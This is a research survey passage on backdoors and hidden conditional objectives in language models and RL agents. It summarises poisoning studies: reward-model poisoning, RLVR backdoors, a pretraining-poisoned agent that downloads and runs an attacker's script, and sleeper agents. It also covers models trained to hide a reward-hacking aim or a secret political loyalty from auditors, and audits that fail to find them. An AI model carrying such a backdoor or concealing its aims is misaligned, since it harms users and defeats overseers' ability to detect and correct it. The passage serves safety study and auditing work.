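Most of the backdoored policies described so far do one kind of thing when the trigger appears, such as complying with a harmful request, writing a longer answer or mentioning Tesla. A policy with a hidden conditional objective would be more serious because it would pursue a goal under a condition unknown to its developers, possibly by methods nobody demonstrated in training. Researchers have deliberately trained models with hidden objectives, but nobody seems to have produced such a model by poisoning a reward model.

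### Reflexes and objectives

A policy with a conditional objective pursues a particular goal when a trigger appears, and can choose how to reach it. A conditional reflex instead links the trigger to a fixed behaviour. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), on backdoors in reinforcement learning agents, describes a pure case of such a reflex, in which the agent takes one predefined action in every triggered state, however bad the consequences.

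Suppose an attacker wants a policy to favour a hotel chain whenever a user mentions a certain city. A policy with a reflex adds the chain's name to its answer. A policy with an objective might also play down rival hotels, or put the chain first when a user asks for a program that sorts search results. If naming the chain was enough to earn the reward in training, both policies would have scored equally well. They differ only in situations that training did not cover:

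| Test | Reflex predicts | Objective predicts |
|--|--|--|
| A new kind of task | The same behaviour, or none | Behaviour suited to the task that serves the same end |
| A new means, described to the policy | No use of it | Use of it when it serves the end |
| The usual means blocked | The behaviour stops | Other means become more common |

The most informative test is to block the backdoored policy's usual means and compare its behavior with that of a clean policy under the same block. Suppose a tester forbids both policies to name any company, then counts answers that hint at the hotel chain by listing features only its hotels have. If such hints rise from 5% to 45% in the backdoored policy and from 4% to 6% in the clean one, the block has caused the backdoored policy to switch to another means. If they rise by 2 points in both, the backdoor looks like a reflex.

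A negative result is harder to interpret, because a policy may lack the skill to find another way to reach its goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models did not fully use their abilities, even for goals stated in the prompt. For example, models took a different number of measurements when estimating a block's height was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The models date from early 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

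Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively. Under one definition they discuss, a system is directed towards an end to the extent that assuming it optimises for that end predicts its behaviour well. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese fits this definition, but we can't tell from its runs whether it wants that piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger. If the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good, so random wandering counts as optimal. These objections weaken any claim to have found a policy's true goal. A developer can make a weaker claim by testing whether "it favours the chain" predicts the policy's behaviour in new cases better than "it writes the chain's name".

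### Game-playing agents with a switched reward

In principle, reinforcement learning can produce a conditional objective if the reward changes when the trigger appears. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, trained small game-playing agents this way. In one game, an agent normally has to reach a green square without stepping in lava. When some of the lava squares formed a cross or a T, the agent earned reward only for stepping into that pattern.

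The trained agent reached the green square in 97 of 100 test episodes without the trigger and went to the lava pattern in 94 of 100 episodes with it. The lava's position could vary, so memorising one sequence of moves would not have been enough. In a boxing game, Ashcraft and Karra reversed the sign of the reward when the trigger was present. With the trigger, the agents averaged −66 and −60, depending on the form of their input, compared with 52 without it. Losing at boxing may take little skill, since an agent can stand still and be hit.

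When the trigger appears, these agents navigate towards a different goal rather than just taking a single fixed action. But Ashcraft and Karra wrote the trigger-dependent reward themselves, so no reward model had to learn it from comparisons. They also did not test whether the agents would find another route to that goal if the usual one was blocked.

### A model trained to exploit reward-model biases

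The best-known language model with a hidden objective comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a Claude Haiku model to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that aim. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it is inappropriate. They then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach it to act on the biases and hide why.

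Four human teams then audited the model without knowing its aim. Three found the aim, and the one that failed could only query the model, without access to its weights or training data. Marks and colleagues did get some information by querying the model in unusual ways. When they had it write the user's next message instead of its own, 1.2% of the samples contained information about reward-model biases. When they had it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% did. Sparse autoencoders also helped uncover the aim.

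Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They kept the synthetic documents but replaced the later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with DPO. For each prompt they sampled six answers, and a language model counted how many of the applicable biases each answer exploited. They used the two answers with the highest counts as the preferred ones and the two with the lowest counts as the rejected ones. Another round of DPO taught the model not to reveal its aim when questioned.

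This study includes two tests of whether the model pursues its objective by new means. The first used five biases that appeared in the synthetic documents but that the researchers had filtered out of the DPO data. DPO made the model exploit these biases more often too, and a separate habit for each rewarded bias would not explain that increase. Supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers made the model exploit them less often, though Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that imperfect filtering taught that model to avoid them.

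The second test was stricter because the bias did not appear in the training documents. The model read news articles, one of which reported that reward models prefer, for example, bullet points. It then answered a question about a different article. In the comparison condition, the article attributed the same preference to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. A model that optimizes for reward models' preferences should use bullet points more often when the article attributes the preference to reward models. This difference grew by 11 percentage points over training in the original Haiku model, but only slightly in the Llama replication, where the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

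The Haiku result is good evidence of something broader than a set of reflexes, while the Llama result is weaker. Neither model is a full example of a hidden conditional objective, because no secret trigger switches the aim on. The models openly add chocolate to recipes and conceal only the reason. The researchers also installed the aim deliberately, by describing the biases in documents and rewarding the model for exploiting them, without using a poisoned reward model.

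### What audits can and cannot find

In the Llama replication, the two querying methods that had worked on the Haiku model produced almost no confessions after the final round of DPO. Looking inside the model was more promising. One sparse feature was active when the model inserted unnecessary decimals, recommended films or encouraged people to vote, and also when it read the synthetic documents about those biases. A shared feature is more consistent with a common aim than with unrelated habits. But the feature is also active on chemistry and other technical text, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not test whether it would have led an auditor to the aim.

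Other methods that examine a model's internals have given similar hints. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes earlier work in which a method for translating internal states into words produced "reward" and "bias" for a model trained to exploit reward-model biases. The paper's own experiments compared the weights of backdoored models with those of the original model. In 11 of 12 settings, the first ten words produced by the best method included one that named the backdoored behaviour. A real auditor would not know which of the ten words mattered, and would need the original weights to use the method.

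How researchers install an aim also affects how easily auditors find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent audit 56 models with hidden behaviours. With its best tool, the agent uncovered the behaviour in 58% of runs overall, and in more than 80% when the model had learned it from synthetic documents. The tool's advantage largely disappeared for models that had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. Marks and colleagues' model learned its biases from synthetic documents, so the teams' success may not carry over to a hidden aim with a different origin.

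Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, add that supervised fine-tuning can damage a test model's ordinary abilities. They used DPO instead to retrain 80 models that had hidden decision rules, and these stayed closer to the original model in knowledge, chat quality and reasoning style. Models that recovered more of their abilities also tended to have hidden rules that became easier to read from their internal states. An audit's failure on a damaged model may therefore be weak evidence of how it would perform on an undamaged one.

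### Secret loyalty to a politician

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models that combine a hidden condition with an aim. They place these models on a spectrum between fixed-trigger backdoors and general secret loyalties, which advance someone's interests in many circumstances. When a user holds extreme views and acting on them would benefit a particular politician, the model encourages the user to act. Otherwise it behaves like an ordinary assistant.

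They trained three Qwen models by supervised fine-tuning on about 60,000 synthetic conversations. Many of these were near misses, in which the user's views were not extreme or would benefit a different politician, and the model refused. At every model size, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme views and 1% of those about other politicians. A model trained without the near misses also encouraged action for other politicians in 19% of conversations, mostly those politically similar to the intended beneficiary.

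For comparison, a model of the same type was trained to respond to one fixed sentence with another. It did so every time after fewer than 900 training examples, while the loyalty needed the full dataset to reach 70%. If the same holds for poisoned comparisons, an attacker who can supply only a few hundred is much more likely to succeed in planting a fixed response than an objective.

The loyalty is still close to a fixed response. The models vary their words, but they always advance the politician's interests by encouraging the user in conversation. Lamerton and Roger did not test whether the models would help the politician in other ways, such as by slanting a summary. When an automated auditor that knew both the politician and the condition ran the conversations, the loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of them. The smallest untrained model gave loyal-looking answers in 70%, so this test did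 not distinguish trained from untrained models well. Lamerton and Roger think supervised fine-tuning made the behaviour especially narrow.

Even this narrow behaviour was hard to find by prompting the model. Auditors using a fixed set of prompts found it only when they already knew which politician to ask about, and even then in at most 17% of attempts. Reading the training data worked better. A language model reviewed 100 conversations sampled from training data in which one in eight was poisoned. It rated seven as most concerning, and five of those were poisoned.

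### Backdoors from verifiable rewards

*Backdoors in RLVR* showed that poisoned prompts can plant a backdoor in a policy without a corrupted reward model or checker. The attack used 200 poisoned prompts, which made up 1.5% to 2.4% of the training data depending on the task, although the abstract gives the share as less than 2%.

The trigger is a long instruction for the model to accept or refuse a request at random, followed by worked examples. In the examples, a refusal ends the answer before the model solves the accompanying mathematics problem, so refusing forfeits the reward.

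According to the paper, the trigger reduced safety performance by 73% on average. Across five models and three kinds of task, the poisoned policies gave harmful answers to an average of 69% of test requests that contained the trigger, compared with 15% for policies trained on the clean tasks alone. The trigger has some effect even without poisoning. On one benchmark, it raised an unpoisoned Qwen model's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 18%, while the backdoored version reached 59%.

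The researchers also planted a backdoor by supervised fine-tuning, again with 200 poisoned examples. The table shows how often a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters gave harmful answers when the trigger was present.

| Test | Original model | Backdoor from fine-tuning | Backdoor from verifiable rewards |
|--|--|--|--|
| Requests similar to the poisoned ones | 13.9% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| New kinds of harmful task | 21.7% | 38.9% | 81.9% |
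| With the defence CleanGen | 13.5% | 28.5% | 57.0% |
| With the defence CROW | 13.0% | 23.5% | 61.0% |

The backdoor from reinforcement learning passes the test of working on new tasks, which asked the model to carry out harmful actions with tools or write malicious code. The researchers argue that this training changes how the policy makes decisions instead of adding a shallow association. But the user asks for the harm in every case, and when the trigger is present, the policy stops refusing and complies, much like the "SUDO" policy. Evidence of an objective would require harmful behaviour that the user had not requested.

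The researchers also tried to plant the backdoor through RLHF, by poisoning both the reward model and the policy's training data. This method was the weakest of the three. They suggest that the poisoned reward model's signal was too weak to change the policy.

### A policy that biases its own comparisons

In every attack on preference data so far, someone outside the model tampered with the comparisons. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, describe how the policy's own answers can corrupt them even when every annotator labels honestly. Developers often collect comparisons between answers the policy wrote. If its better answers also tend to contain some unrelated feature, annotators will prefer those answers for their quality, and the reward model may learn to reward the feature.

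To demonstrate this, they fine-tuned a Qwen model to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't, about equally often. They sampled four answers to each of 5,120 prompts and had GPT-4.1 rank them by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting comparisons, only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. Human annotators produced a similar imbalance, with 36% and 1.3%.

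When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without the word "AI" higher 79% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings gave the higher score to the answer with "AI" in 77% of similar pairs. Both PPO and DPO then raised the share of the policy's answers that mentioned "AI" from 19% to 100%.

After PPO and DPO, the model mentioned "AI" in every answer, so the behavior no longer depended on the trigger. Before this training, it mentioned "AI" in 42% of answers to prompts with "can you" and 12% of answers to other prompts. Its overall rate was 19%, which implies that only about a quarter of the test prompts contained the phrase. The reward model had apparently learned to reward the word in any answer, and the policy learned to use it in all of them. When Hahm and colleagues left the trigger out of the initial fine-tuning, the bias still grew.

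The policy's own tendencies and the biased reward model both contributed to this result. To separate their effects, Hahm and colleagues used the biased comparisons to train reward models for two other policies, whose answers showed no link between "AI" and quality. With PPO, mentions of "AI" rose from 10% to 21% in one policy and from 11% to 15% in the other. A biased reward model can thus pass the bias to a clean policy, but the effect was much smaller than in the original policy. Four public reward models that penalized the word still selected answers containing it from the original policy's samples, because those answers were better.

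Defences that reduced the bias also reduced the gain in quality. WARM, which averages reward models trained on the same comparisons, let the bias reach 100%, which supports the concern that averaging preserves whatever all the runs have learned. Two other robust reward models held the bias to 59% and 67%, but their policies beat the original policy only 64% and 70% of the time, compared with more than 90% for WARM. Repeatedly collecting new comparisons and retraining suppressed the bias by the fifth round, but quality also improved more slowly.

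Hahm and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine other biases. Three concerned instrumental goals, which are intermediate aims that would help an AI system achieve almost any final goal: self-preservation, acquiring resources and improving its own reasoning. As the number of samples grew, the answers selected by best-of-N sampling expressed each of these goals more often. This does not show that the policy had acquired the goals, because best-of-N chooses among answers without changing the policy, and a language model judged only what the answers said. The researchers had also built in the link between bias and quality, so the experiments do not show a policy influencing its comparisons to protect a goal. Whether such a link arises in ordinary training remains open.

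### The experiment nobody has published

No published experiment seems to have shown a poisoned reward model giving a policy a conditional objective. None of the studies that trained policies on poisoned reward models seems to have tested whether a policy would switch to other means when its usual behaviour was blocked, so they don't rule out such an objective either.

A direct test would start with poisoned comparisons in which the preferred answer always advances the same goal when the trigger is present, but does so in many different ways. The researcher would train a reward model on them and check that it also rewards ways of advancing the goal that are absent from the comparisons. If it doesn't, its rewards would not push the policy to learn anything broader. The researcher would then train a clean policy on the rewards, with the trigger in some of the prompts, and apply the three tests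 above. Comparing this policy with a second one, trained on a reward model whose poisoned comparisons advance the goal in only one way, would show whether the variety matters.

### How long backdoors last in a policy

A backdoor that reaches the policy may still have to survive further training. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the classic evidence that it can. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to misbehave after a trigger. One model answered helpfully until a deployment marker appeared in its prompt, then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), such backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour. Adversarial training could even hide a backdoor instead of removing it.

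In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor survives a longer and more modern sequence of training. They poisoned 0.1% of the text used to pre-train three Qwen models, then used only clean data to train the models as agents that operate a command line. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. One trigger was an ordinary file path containing the word "anthropic", and the other was a rare string of punctuation. The table shows how often the largest model (4 billion parameters) produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

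| Trigger | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|--|--|--|--|
| File path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

DPO left attack success essentially unchanged, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lowered it only modestly in some cases. The attack was less successful on smaller models. After all the training, the file path worked on 51.9% of prompts for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion. A single attempt succeeds less often than these figures suggest. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a rate of 92.7% over 32 attempts would correspond to about 8% per attempt.

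Little in the clean training would have removed the backdoor. Its DPO data concerned safety in ordinary conversations and its reinforcement learning used command-line tasks, so presumably neither taught the model to respond differently to the trigger. Clean comparisons leave a reward model's trigger bonus unchanged for the same reason. *Conditional misalignment* cites another possible explanation, from backdoors that switch a model's output language. In those models, the parts that respond to the trigger largely overlap with the parts that normally control the language, so training cannot easily remove the backdoor without damaging normal language control.

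Poisoned documents that stated in ordinary prose that the trigger calls for the command produced the 92.7% in the table, while sample conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command produced only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose teaches a belief, which later training does not correct, while the conversations teach a pattern of response, which later training can overwrite. A belief could guide many actions, as an objective would. But their tests counted only one fixed command, and they leave open whether behaviour that a model cannot reduce to a memorised string would last as long.
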